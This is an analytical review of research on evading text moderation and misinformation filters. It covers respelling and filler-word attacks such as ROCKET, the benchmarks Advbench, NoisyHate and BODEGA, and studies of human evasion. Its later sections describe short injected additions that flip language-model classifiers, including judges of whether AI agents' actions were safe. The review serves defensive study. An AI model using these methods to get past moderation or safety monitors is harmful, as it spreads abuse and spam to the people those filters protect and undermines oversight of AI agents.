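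TextBugger succeeded against ParallelDots on 92.0% of long film reviews and 82.1% of toxic comments. A survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, seems to contradict this. They submitted adversarial examples from recent papers, including the TextBugger paper, to ParallelDots, which classified most of them correctly. They concluded that attacks on text were not yet practical.

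The two tests differed because TextBugger used ParallelDots's confidence scores to search for weaknesses in that service, while Wang and colleagues reused texts that earlier researchers had generally designed to fool other models. Li and colleagues found a similar drop in success when they reused their own texts this way. Toxic comments they had altered to fool their own classifiers also fooled ParallelDots only 28.1% to 54.3% of the time. ParallelDots may also have changed between the tests, because Li and colleagues had reported their findings to the companies, which promised fixes.

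Both results are therefore believable, but neither describes an attack on an ordinary website. TextBugger had scores and no accounts to lose, while the survey did not adapt its texts to the service. Someone posting on a website gets less feedback than TextBugger did but can still adapt their text, because they have a few attempts and get a yes-or-no answer to each.

Newer tests come closer to this position. Liu and colleagues ran SSPAttack on Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud using only the predicted labels, and had to change about 8% and 6% of the words, respectively. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. Its test texts include variations in language, but it doesn't search for changes that fool a particular service. Such an audit can still help an attacker, who can exploit a published weakness without making any queries.

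Before querying any moderation system, Yang and colleagues showed human readers text arranged in different ways and kept the arrangements that people could still understand. They then tried these on thirteen moderation systems, including commercial ones, and three attempts per message were enough to evade nearly all detection. Even if a platform had rejected all three attempts, the account would have remained below the seven violations that triggered Meta's first restriction in 2023. A strict limit on queries therefore offers little protection against an attacker who already knows what kind of change will work, though the experiments didn't test what a platform's human moderators would have caught.

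## How people evade text filters in practice

Many attack papers assume the attacker has experience in language technology, but Chen and colleagues point out that "everyone can be an attacker in reality".

### What security companies see

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched for sophisticated attacks in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to examine screenshots of webpages. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool it. The others were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

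The 100 pages used simple tricks. In 25 the company's name appeared in a different style, in 23 the logo was blurry, and 16 left out the name. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that any of these attackers used a model's parameters to calculate their changes, but they accept that only the attackers could confirm this. Their sample leaves out any page that the detector classified as safe with high confidence, which is the result a skilled attacker would want.

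Their account of Facebook's defences against spam suggests another reason skill in machine learning may not help much. The classifiers that examine a post's content are the last of four layers. The earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, so even perfectly chosen synonyms won't help a spammer whose account looks fake. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

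Skilled attacks can take a long time. In a phishing-evasion competition that Apruzzese and colleagues examined, the winning pair made only 320 queries but finished a month after a lone contestant who needed 608.

### People compared with algorithms

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether ordinary people can fool a text classifier by changing words, as attack algorithms do (*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*). They trained 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, then gave them real reviews to alter. The workers could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round of changes, they saw the classifier's new confidence. Other people then judged whether the altered reviews were positive or negative.

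The study compared 170 of these attempts with four algorithms' attacks on the same reviews:

| Attacker | Flipped the label | Successes that kept their sentiment | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People made far fewer queries, but the figure of 10.9 leaves out the queries needed to work out which words mattered most to the classifier. The screen highlighted those words for them. If finding them took one query per word, a 200-word review would add 200 queries. The people were also slow, taking an average of about 28 minutes per review, partly because the study required at least 15 rounds of changes.

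Expertise didn't seem to help, as researchers with experience in language technology succeeded less often than the crowd workers, although the paper doesn't give their score. The rules mattered more. In a practice task that let the workers write their own reviews, 80% of the reviews fooled the classifier, before any check on how people would read them. Limiting attackers to word swaps therefore probably makes them look less capable than they are.

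In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) looked more closely at the examples that had kept their sentiment. The substitutes people chose were more common words than those the algorithms chose, and were closer in meaning to the original words than those of every algorithm except the genetic attack. But the participants were paid and followed a researcher's rules, so their choices show what people can do with synonyms, not whether real evaders use them.

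### Respellings collected from the web

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied respellings that people had written without being asked to. It combined nine datasets from sources likely to contain offensive language, totaling 18.3 million texts, including tweets, search queries, and comments from Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites. A program called ANTHRO gives each word a code based on its sound, so "democrats" and "demokRATs" share a code. To find respellings of a word, it looks up others with the same code and keeps those that differ by only a few letters. It extracted more than 600,000 respellings.

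People repeated letters ("diiirty"), inserted hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), replaced letters with symbols, used letters that sound alike ("republikan"), and capitalised part of a word to highlight another word inside it ("democRATs"). Unlike a synonym swap, these respellings usually leave the original word recognisable.

To see whether published attacks produce similar respellings, Le and colleagues used each attack to generate every variant it could of a set of offensive words, then searched for the variants in real comments. On Reddit, they tried five words and counted a variant only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they tried more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

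| Source of the variants | Found on Reddit | Found on news sites |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER (adds accents to letters) | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.3% |

ANTHRO has a built-in advantage because it offers only variants that somebody has already written. The version of DeepWordBug in this test used lookalike characters, not the original's full range of misspellings. A rare misspelling may still be realistic, since an attacker might prefer one that is new to the filter.

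Le and colleagues also built an attack from their collection, but it follows the victim model's confidence scores, as TextBugger does. It therefore combines realistic spellings with access that few real evaders have. In their test of Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, human spellings applied at random did much less damage than an attack that searched for the most damaging misspellings. Perspective caught 95% of 200 toxic comments in their original form and 82% after a program had respelled half the words at random. It caught only 12% when the attack could search misspellings from both ANTHRO and TextBugger. (The paper calls this measure precision, but since every comment was toxic, it is presumably the share detected.)

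Many of the respellings in such a collection were never meant to evade anything. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which presents a search tool for them, defines them without requiring that they fool a model. Someone who writes "democRATs", for example, uses capitals to make an insult more visible. Such changes can still affect test results. After three steps to clean up the spelling, ANTHRO's attack beat TextBugger by 84% to 64% against RoBERTa, but lost by 63% to 69% against a version of BERT that, unlike RoBERTa, ignores capital letters.

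### NoisyHate

Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, used these respellings to build a test for moderation systems:

1. They took about two million public comments that people had already rated for toxicity. They removed symbols, numbers and emojis, and discarded sentences containing non-standard words.
2. They used a BERT classifier to find the word that contributed most to each sentence's toxicity score.
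3. They replaced that word with a respelling from ANTHRO, favouring the less common types.
4. They asked five crowd workers to judge each result, and kept 1,339 of the 2,120 sentences.

Respelling a single word per sentence lowered Perspective's detection rate from 81.4% to 67.2%. BERT, the next best on the altered sentences, detected 55.7% of them. Correcting the spelling first would solve only part of the problem, because the best of four spelling checkers restored 75.5% of the altered words.

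People invented the respellings in NoisyHate, but nobody wrote its test sentences to evade a filter. The first step removed evasions that commenters had used, and in the third, a program inserted others. The third step deliberately favoured rare respellings, so the benchmark's mix doesn't show how often people use each type. NoisyHate is a good test of whether a filter recognises human spellings, but it doesn't measure how much abuse gets past a platform's filter.

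### The evasions nobody caught

Both collections depend on knowing which word to look for. ANTHRO can match "republikan" with "republican" because they sound alike, but it can't link "unalive" to "kill". It also can't find the harmless filler that some people add to get a message past a filter, because the filler may be spelled normally.

Annotators also mislabel coded insults as harmless when they don't understand them, and NoisyHate leaves these out because it includes only comments labelled toxic. Failed evasions may be missing too, because sites blocked them before anyone could collect them. Calculating an evasion success rate requires the number of attempts and the number that worked, and these collections contain neither.

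Interviews can fill part of this gap. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) studies "algospeak", language altered so that people will understand it but moderation software won't. It uses a classification based on 70 examples from interviews with content creators. The creators can explain code words that a spelling search would miss, though people spreading abuse or fraud may be less willing to discuss their methods.

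### Whether simple attacks will last

People may use simple evasions only because those evasions still work. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point about malware in 2022. Many common attacks already got past detection, so Berlin asked of adversarial examples, "why prioritize this one?" This is a sensible way for a company to assign staff, but it doesn't predict what attackers will do once the common attacks stop working. A benchmark based on the evasions people use now could therefore make a filter look safer than it will be against future attackers.

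Some older tricks no longer work. In 2017, researchers lowered Perspective's toxicity score for one sentence from 0.80 to 0.13 by writing "moron" as "mo.ron". When Ye and colleagues tried the altered sentence in 2022, it scored 0.86.

Fillies and colleagues tested methods that evaders might use next. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered one to five words in each, using seven methods. They then asked seven language models whether each of the 700 resulting items contained misinformation. When letters were replaced with numbers or symbols, six of the models still caught most of the statements with five words altered. Code words were much better at evading detection. For six models, an estimated 1.7 to 2.7 code words were enough to get half the statements past. For GPT-4o mini, the paper gives two estimates, 2.7 and 3.7.

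Code words are also harder to understand. Fillies and colleagues describe the evader's problem as choosing the amount of alteration, d, that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

where U is the share of readers who understand the message and D is the probability that the filter detects it. Suppose that 95% of readers understand a respelling and 40% understand a code word, and that a filter catches the respelling 80% of the time and the code word 30% of the time. The respelling reaches 19% of its intended readers and the code word reaches 28%. Against a weaker filter that catches only half the respellings, the respelling reaches 47.5% and is the better choice. An evader who uses simple respellings today may therefore have good reason to change methods when the filter improves, without becoming any more skilled.

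These numbers are invented. The experiment can't supply real ones because it had no human readers and instead measured understanding by asking the same language models to reconstruct the altered words. GPT-4o mini recovered a single code word in only 40% of cases, but a community that has used a code word for months would do much better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may recognise more of the code words.

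### What language models change

Attackers already use language models to write spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, language models generated 51% of the spam in the email security company's data, and a much smaller share of other kinds of email attack. Researchers calibrated the detector of AI-written text on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote, so any it flagged were false alarms. The data covers only malicious emails that Barracuda caught, so the share among those it missed could be quite different.

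Attackers mainly use AI to correct typos and grammar, not to change their strategies, according to the study's lead author, quoted by Columbia Engineering, whose researchers worked on the study. These attackers no longer need to write good English themselves. The study also found signs that attackers were generating several versions of the same email. Berlin had argued that building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common features takes more effort than finding one adversarial example. For text, a language model now does much of what such a tool would do.

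It is less clear how much this helps attackers get past filters. Teesside University researchers tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4. Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. The sample is small and there are no comparable figures for emails written by people, so these results don't show that GPT-4's writing helped the emails get through.

The evidence that language models help attackers persuade people is stronger. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a program searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and wrote each of them a tailored email. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether the generic ones were written by a person or a language model. The advantage came from the personal details, which attackers once had to research by hand.

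Someone who can't program can now ask a chatbot to write and run a search for a filter's weaknesses. Libraries such as TextAttack had already made this fairly easy for people with basic programming skills. But whoever runs the search still can't see the filter's scores and risks account penalties. On Facebook, the rapid automated queries would also have to get past the first layer of defence.

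## Advbench: security tasks and a simple attack

Chen and colleagues tried to act on their own criticisms of the field by assembling ten datasets, called Advbench. They used these to compare well-known academic attacks with ROCKET, an automatic attack they built from the crude tricks that people use against filters. (AdvBench, from 2023, is an unrelated set of harmful requests for testing chatbots.)

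### What earlier papers tested

They first surveyed 11 papers on attacks published between 2018 and 2021. All 11 tested sentiment classification, mostly on film or business reviews. Nine used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and eight used news topics. Only three included a task that a real attacker might care about. Jin et al. and Li et al. used fake news, and Qi et al. used hate speech.

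Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 11 papers, so the share they found isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field. Their survey does cover several attacks that later studies use for comparison, including TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. The habit continues in the 2026 papers on PivotAttack and LBA.

### The five tasks and their labels

Advbench has two datasets for each of five tasks. The lengths below are for the balanced versions, which have similar numbers of harmful and harmless texts.

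| Task | Dataset | What the classifier must tell apart | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN | Satire, hoaxes and propaganda from news agency articles | 499 |
| Misinformation | SATNews | Satire from news | 647 |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB | Unverified from verified reviews of beauty products | 100 |
| Disinformation | CGFake | Computer-generated from human product reviews | 67 |
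| Toxicity | HSOL | Hateful or offensive tweets from others | 14 |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw2018 | Toxic Wikipedia comments from others | 58 |
| Spam | Enron | Spam from ordinary email | 312 |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | Spam from ordinary email | 309 |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | Sensitive from other passages in company email | 22 |
| Sensitive information | FAS | Sensitive from other passages in company email | 29 |

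People try to get spam and abuse past filters, so these tasks are a clear improvement on classifying film reviews. Some of the other labels fit their tasks poorly.

The satire in SATNews comes from 14 self-declared satire websites. Their writers want readers to get the joke, unlike someone passing off a false story as true. LUN does include hoaxes and propaganda, but hoaxes count as disinformation under Chen and colleagues' own definitions, which describe disinformation as deliberate fabrication and misinformation as falsehood with "objective" causes, such as misreporting.

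Both datasets also label articles by source, so a classifier can score well by recognising a publication's style without judging whether a story is true. BERT classified 99.2% of the LUN articles correctly, which would be implausibly high if the task required checking facts. LUN is still used outside Advbench, as one of three datasets on which *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) tests fake-news detectors.

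The Amazon-LB label records only whether a review is "verified", meaning Amazon can match it to a purchase. An honest review can be unverified because the reviewer bought the face cream in a shop, and a seller can get a dishonest review verified by secretly refunding the buyer. In HSOL, Chen and colleagues merged hate speech with merely offensive language, so a tweet that swears without attacking anyone can count as "hate".

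The ten datasets are also less varied than they appear. Enron, EDENCE and FAS all draw on one company's emails, and the spam in the Enron dataset comes partly from the SpamAssassin collection.

### How the benchmark ranks an attacker's goals

Chen and colleagues use one measurement for each goal. They give first priority to the attack success rate, validity as rated by people, and the number of queries, and second priority to edit distance, perplexity and added grammar errors.

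Advbench defines validity separately for each task. A toxic comment must still be abusive, for example, and a spam message must still contain its illegal or time-wasting content. Changes to the rest of the text don't matter, so an insult hidden in a cake recipe would count as valid.

Using one ranking for all five tasks causes a problem, though. Fake reviews, fake news and much spam have to convince their readers, but none of the first-priority measurements shows whether a reader would believe the altered text.

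### How ROCKET works

The rules in ROCKET come from messages that evaders had posted, the experience of people who work on filters, research papers, reports on attack competitions, and the researchers' own intuition. They kept only rules that were common, cheap to run and easy to apply without outside resources. Five of the six change a word's spelling:

- insert a space ("foo lish");
- insert an irrelevant character ("foo^lish");
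- delete a character ("foolih");
- swap two neighbouring characters ("fooilsh");
- substitute a character ("foo1ish").

The sixth adds distracting words before or after the message. Chen and colleagues counted words to find those relatively common in texts with the label the attacker wants, such as ordinary email for a spammer. They then picked ones that would not interfere with the message.

The search needs only the victim model's decisions:

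1. Add the distracting words to the original text.
2. List the words in the text, leaving out stop words such as "the".
3. Pick a small batch of words from the list at random.
4. Apply randomly chosen spelling rules to the batch and query the victim model. Repeat until the label changes or the attempts for this batch run out.
5. If the label hasn't changed, remove the batch from the list and pick another.

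ROCKET doesn't try to work out which words matter most. This saves the queries that TextFooler and DeepWordBug spend on ranking words.

### Results against BERT

The victim models were BERT classifiers, one for each dataset. Chen and colleagues ran ROCKET and five older attacks, giving each attack only the classifiers' decisions. They tested DeepWordBug at a lighter and a heavier setting. The table shows success rates for three of the attacks, with the average number of queries in brackets.

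| Dataset | ROCKET | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug (heavier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 7.2% (300) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.2% (287) |
| SATNews | 4.4% (324) | 30.6% (5,102) | 1.9% (431) |
| Amazon-LB | 38.7% (219) | 43.0% (1,625) | 12.4% (162) |
| CGFake | 97.2% (37) | 94.6% (401) | 68.8% (75) |
| HSOL | 72.4% (19) | 56.8% (139) | 85.4% (22) |
| Jigsaw2018 | 64.2% (79) | 40.4% (451) | 57.6% (46) |
| Enron | 6.5% (57) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.0% (182) |
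| SpamAssassin | 1.1% (60) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.0% (264) |
| EDENCE | 84.5% (21) | 90.3% (141) | 79.9% (27) |
| FAS | 82.0% (53) | 92.4% (306) | 77.6% (40) |

ROCKET had the highest success rate on four datasets (LUN, CGFake, Jigsaw2018 and Enron), although its lead on LUN was only 0.2 percentage points. BERT-Attack led on five and DeepWordBug on one. TextFooler, PWWS and SememePSO never came first.

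#### Why spam and misinformation were hard to attack

No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the spam. On misinformation, only BERT-Attack on SATNews exceeded 7.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute these low rates to the lack of confidence scores and to distinctive features that make these texts easy to classify.

Length may also have contributed to the attacks' poor results on four of the datasets, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Those four have the longest texts, averaging over 300 words. On each of the other six, the best attack succeeded at least 43% of the time. Respelling a few words changes little of a 500-word article. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so filler at the end of a long article may never have reached it.

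#### How much effort ROCKET saves

ROCKET made far fewer queries than BERT-Attack on every dataset, and Chen and colleagues found that it also did better under strict query limits on the three datasets where they tested this. Its low averages on spam, 57 and 60 queries, are less impressive because it probably just stopped early. Its spam settings allow 30 changes and two passes, which would make about 60 attempts.

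The comparison with DeepWordBug, published four years earlier, is also closer than it looks. The averages must include failed attacks, because DeepWordBug has an average of 182 queries on Enron, where it almost never succeeded. Dividing each average by the success rate therefore gives the number of queries per success:

| Dataset | ROCKET | DeepWordBug (heavier) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon-LB | 565 | 1,310 |
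| CGFake | 38 | 109 |
| HSOL | 26 | 25 |
| Jigsaw2018 | 123 | 80 |
| EDENCE | 25 | 33 |
| FAS | 64 | 52 |

By this measure, which Chen and colleagues don't report, ROCKET is much more efficient on reviews but has no clear advantage on toxic comments or sensitive information.

The older attacks were also at a disadvantage because all five were designed to rely on confidence scores. The survey lists a 2021 attack by Maheshwary and colleagues that needs only the model's decisions, but the experiments don't include it. The results therefore show that ROCKET works better without scores than attacks designed to use them, but they don't show whether it beats attacks designed for the same conditions.

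### Counting only the attacks that keep their message

BERT-Attack's high success rates matter less if its changes destroy the message. For the disinformation and toxicity tasks, three annotators compared 100 altered texts per attack with their originals. They scored each text 2 if the harmful meaning fully survived, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was gone. ROCKET averaged 1.78 on disinformation and 1.98 on toxicity, while BERT-Attack averaged 0.45 and 0.35.

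A rough way to combine the two results is to multiply the success rate by the validity score divided by 2. Chen and colleagues don't do this, but their figures for the HSOL tweets give the following:

| Attack | Success rate | Validity (out of 2) | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.98 | 72% |
| DeepWordBug (heavier) | 85.4% | 1.03 | 44% |
| DeepWordBug (lighter) | 56.4% | 1.45 | 41% |
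| SememePSO | 66.9% | 0.69 | 23% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 | 10% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 0.94 | 5% |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 | 5% |

The adjusted figures are approximate because the validity scores combine tweets with Wikipedia comments and ambiguous texts get half credit. Even so, ROCKET's lead is large. On Amazon-LB, the same calculation gives 34% for ROCKET and 19% for SememePSO, the next best.

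These ratings are the strongest evidence for ROCKET, but they cover only two of the five tasks. The disinformation scores are also hard to interpret, because the text of a beauty review may not show whether Amazon verified it. An annotator can judge whether the review still praises the product, but not whether the original praise was dishonest.

### A defence designed for synonyms

Chen and colleagues also passed the successful attacks through a detector that Mozes, Stenetorp and co-authors published in 2021. It looks for rare words that might have replaced more common ones, then tries to restore the original text. The table shows the share of successful attacks the detector caught.

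| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug (heavier) | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-LB | 73.7% | 43.9% | 11.9% | 35.1% |
| CGFake | 7.7% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| HSOL | 86.0% | 33.5% | 1.4% | 30.0% |
| Jigsaw2018 | 33.1% | 22.4% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| EDENCE | 53.2% | 33.9% | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| FAS | 63.8% | 37.9% | 1.8% | 13.1% |

The detector successfully restored even fewer of ROCKET's texts, between 0.3% and 14.2% depending on the dataset. Chen and colleagues conclude that DeepWordBug and ROCKET consistently evade the defence better than word-level attacks. That claim is a little too strong, since DeepWordBug did worse than three word-level attacks on CGFake, and ROCKET barely differed from BERT-Attack on Jigsaw2018.

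The experiment supports the paper's advice to test defences against simple attacks, because a defence that works well against synonyms can miss most misspellings. It doesn't show that ROCKET is hard to stop, because the experiments include neither a spelling corrector nor a rule against repeated words, both of which a defender expecting ROCKET would use.

### 180 copies of "peace"

Repeated words matter a great deal on the toxicity task. According to the settings in the paper's appendix, ROCKET used the following distracting words:

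| Task | Word | Copies before the text | Copies after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | reuters | 5 | 30 |
| Disinformation | up | 3 | 8 |
| Toxicity | peace | 0 | 180 |
| Spam | > | 10 | 30 |
| Sensitive information | any | 0 | 20 |

An average HSOL tweet has 14 words, so after the attack adds 180 copies of "peace", that word makes up about 93% of the text. The average edit distance on this dataset is 1,083 characters. The added copies account for 1,080 of them, at six characters each including the space, which leaves only three or four characters of changes to the tweet itself.

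Chen and colleagues don't discuss this calculation, but it means that the attack that fooled the classifier on 72.4% of HSOL could not have been posted on Twitter, now X. An ordinary post there can have at most 280 characters, and the limit was 140 when researchers collected the tweets. The filler also helps to explain the validity score of 1.98, since the insult itself is almost unchanged and easy to recognise. The paper reports no success rate for the filler alone or for a shorter version, so readers can't tell how well ROCKET would work within the limit.

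Chen and colleagues reproduce a real Chinese advertisement for leaked sexual photographs that ends with a few unrelated words about teeth and swollen gums. Its writer used an idea similar to the simple attack, in one short phrase. A platform could easily block any message that repeats a word 180 times, but it is much harder to write a rule against a phrase about dental health.

The problem is less serious elsewhere in the benchmark, because Wikipedia comments can be long and the other tasks use at most 40 copies of a word. But a product review that ends "up up up up up up up up" is unlikely to persuade many people to buy the product, and a news story with 35 copies of "reuters" around it would look absurd. These texts keep their message in the sense the annotators judged, but they fail to persuade readers as the attacker wanted.

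#### The surprising fluency scores

ROCKET's altered tweets had much lower perplexity than the originals, with a fall of 98% on HSOL. Lower perplexity normally indicates more fluent text, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the language model was trained on so much informal writing that it assigned high probability to text like ROCKET's.

Repetition is a simpler explanation. After a dozen copies of "peace", a language model will confidently predict another. Suppose that each of a tweet's 14 words has a probability of 1 in 500, which gives a perplexity of 500, and that each of the 180 added words has a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text is then

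[500¹⁴ × (1/0.9)¹⁸⁰]^(1/194) ≈ 1.7

The scores across the tasks fit this explanation. Perplexity fell by 96% to 98% with 180 copies. With 20 copies, it fell by 46% on one dataset and rose by 34% on the other, and with 11 copies it more than doubled. Perplexity therefore can't show that these texts read well, which is another reason to give it low priority.

#### Knowledge and queries that the results leave out

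Chen and colleagues present ROCKET as an attack that anyone could use without expertise. But they found its distracting words by counting words in labelled examples of each task, and they chose the words, the number of copies and the batch size partly based on how well the attack performed. An outsider would need queries to do the same tuning, and the averages don't include those queries. An abusive commenter might guess that "peace" sounds harmless, but probably wouldn't guess that 180 copies work well.

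Every result comes from the BERT-base model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the resources needed to test ten datasets. A word that fools one classifier may not fool another, particularly if the first learned an accidental association between that word and a label.

### Who has used Advbench since

The code and data are in thunlp's GitHub repository *Advbench* (2022), which was last updated in February 2023. It had 50 stars and five forks by April 2025, which suggests a fairly small following.

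*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) makes the fullest later use of Advbench, testing an attack on eight of its ten datasets and leaving out the two on misinformation. The attack makes no queries to the victim model. It trains a substitute classifier on the other dataset for the same task, keeps the first half of the original text, and has a language model write a new second half meant to mislead the classifier.

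Na and colleagues compared Q-faker, which makes no queries, with older attacks limited to ten queries per text. TextFooler's success rate was 0.0% on both spam datasets and both sensitive-information datasets, and 0.2% on HSOL, where DeepWordBug's was 7.1%. Q-faker's success rate was 54.6% on EDENCE and 43.3% on FAS, the two sensitive-information datasets, but only 5.1% and 0.7% on the spam datasets.

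The substitute model may have been trained on data closer to the target's than an outside attacker could get. Na and colleagues describe the paired datasets as independently collected, but EDENCE and FAS both come from Enron's emails, and the two spam datasets share a source of spam. Success on sensitive information could therefore depend partly on training the substitute on the same company's emails.

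They also adopted Advbench's datasets without its definition of validity. In one example from EDENCE, the original sentence places two people in "enrons office of the chairman", but the altered one places them only in "the same enrons group", which omits the information an attacker would be trying to leak. Raters gave the altered FAS texts 3.84 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but that score doesn't show whether the sensitive detail survived.

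ROCKET has had less influence on how researchers compare attacks. Na and colleagues don't use it as a baseline, and neither do Guo and colleagues, who compared LBA with two score-based and four decision-based attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four sensitive classification tasks, a choice similar to Advbench's, but its adversarial texts are still meant to look natural and stay similar to the original.

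Citations are an unreliable measure of how much Advbench is used, because it gets confused with an unrelated benchmark called AdvBench. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime, credits Chen and colleagues with a dataset of 520 questions. Their ten datasets contain more than 200,000 texts, while the unrelated AdvBench has 520 harmful requests.

### Language models as classifiers

Many developers would now use a general language model to classify text. Na and colleagues tested Q-faker's altered texts on four such models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and had not been trained for the task. On SpamAssassin, the attack succeeded 2.9% to 13.0% of the time. On HSOL, it succeeded about 43% of the time against LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma 2, and 8.8% against DeepSeek.

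The result for tweets may not be valid, because replacing the second half of a 14-word tweet can easily remove the offensive word. A model that then calls the new tweet harmless is correct. The published human ratings cover FAS and SpamAssassin, but not HSOL, the tweet dataset.

Other work suggests that spam classification is fairly resistant. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested language models on altered text-message spam and found GPT-4 strongly resistant without extra training. A version of LLaMA trained for the task kept an accuracy of 96.4% to 98.2%. DeepSeek was weaker, especially when the messages contained invisible or reordered characters.

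Misinformation detection looks much less secure in newer tests than in Advbench. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that check short claims against evidence. Their attack used language models to reword each claim, saw only true-or-false decisions and made at most ten queries. It succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims against modern systems and 97% against an older one. These systems have to assess the claim itself, whereas a classifier trained on LUN or SATNews can rely on a publication's style. The low attack success rates on those datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well fact-checking systems resist attack.

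Adding far fewer than 180 words can also fool a language model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer to a question about a text. Standard prompt injections changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 tests. A search guided by the probabilities then found additions that did change answers, though they were limited to 32 tokens and were not allowed to name the subject of the question. One addition per dataset, found using ten documents, changed the answer on 43% of documents not used in the search.

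Most of their questions, such as whether a news text is about sport, would fail Advbench's test of relevance. Two datasets do concern security, since the task is to judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe. The additions worked on 3% of cases in one and 30% in the other. The search also requires the model's probabilities, but one addition found on scientific papers changed 90% to 100% of answers in five other datasets with no further queries. An attacker could therefore run the search on their own account and use the result against someone else's application.

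## BODEGA: scoring attacks on misinformation detectors

When a platform blocks a post as misinformation, the user can reword it and try again. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates this. Like Advbench, BODEGA tests attacks on tasks that real attackers might care about. But its score rewards small changes, which are a secondary goal in Advbench.

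### Tasks and victim models

BODEGA has four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack.

| Task | Text | What counts as non-credible |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | A news article | An article from a website that journalists rated as hyperpartisan |
| Propaganda | One sentence from a news article | A sentence that uses any of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | A claim that the evidence refutes |
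| Rumours | A Twitter thread | A thread that starts with a rumour |

Only the fact-checking labels depend on whether a statement is false. A partisan article can be accurate, and some rumours turn out to be true. The news labels also describe the website instead of the article, as in two of Advbench's datasets.

Przybyła and colleagues trained four victim models for each task: a small neural network called a BiLSTM, BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

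The benchmark has two attack scenarios. In the untargeted one, any change in the victim model's decision counts as a success, even if it corrects a mistake. The targeted scenario is closer to a real attack. It uses only non-credible texts that the victim model correctly flagged, and the attack must get the model to classify them as credible.

### What the attacker knows

BODEGA's attacker sees the victim model's decisions and confidence scores, knows its general design and has its training data. Przybyła and colleagues call this "grey-box" access. They argue that full access to the model is unrealistic, but that an attacker could guess a lot about it because many developers build on the same few pre-trained models. They acknowledge that real platforms currently reveal far less than BODEGA gives its attacker. They don't limit the number of queries, but report how many each attack makes.

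The attacker can also change everything the classifier reads, including the replies in a Twitter thread and the Wikipedia evidence. One successful attack left the claim unchanged and replaced a comma in the evidence with a question mark. Przybyła and colleagues point out that people do tamper with Wikipedia, but someone who can edit the evidence could just change the fact in it.

### How the score works

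Most studies set a minimum similarity and count how many attacks succeed within it. Przybyła and colleagues saw no good way to choose that minimum, since it is unclear how many words of a news story can change before it loses its credibility. BODEGA therefore requires a changed decision and scores the similarity:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

- **Confusion** is 1 if the victim model's decision changed and 0 if it did not.
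- **Semantic similarity** comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning. For longer texts, the program pairs up the most similar sentences and averages their scores.
- **Character similarity** is 1 − L/N, where N is the length of the longer text and L is the Levenshtein distance, a form of edit distance that counts single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions.

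Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1. An attack's overall result is its average score across all the texts, with failures counting as 0. A result of 0.5 could therefore mean that the attack changed every decision using texts that scored 0.5 for similarity, or that it changed half the decisions with almost invisible edits.

#### Two invented examples

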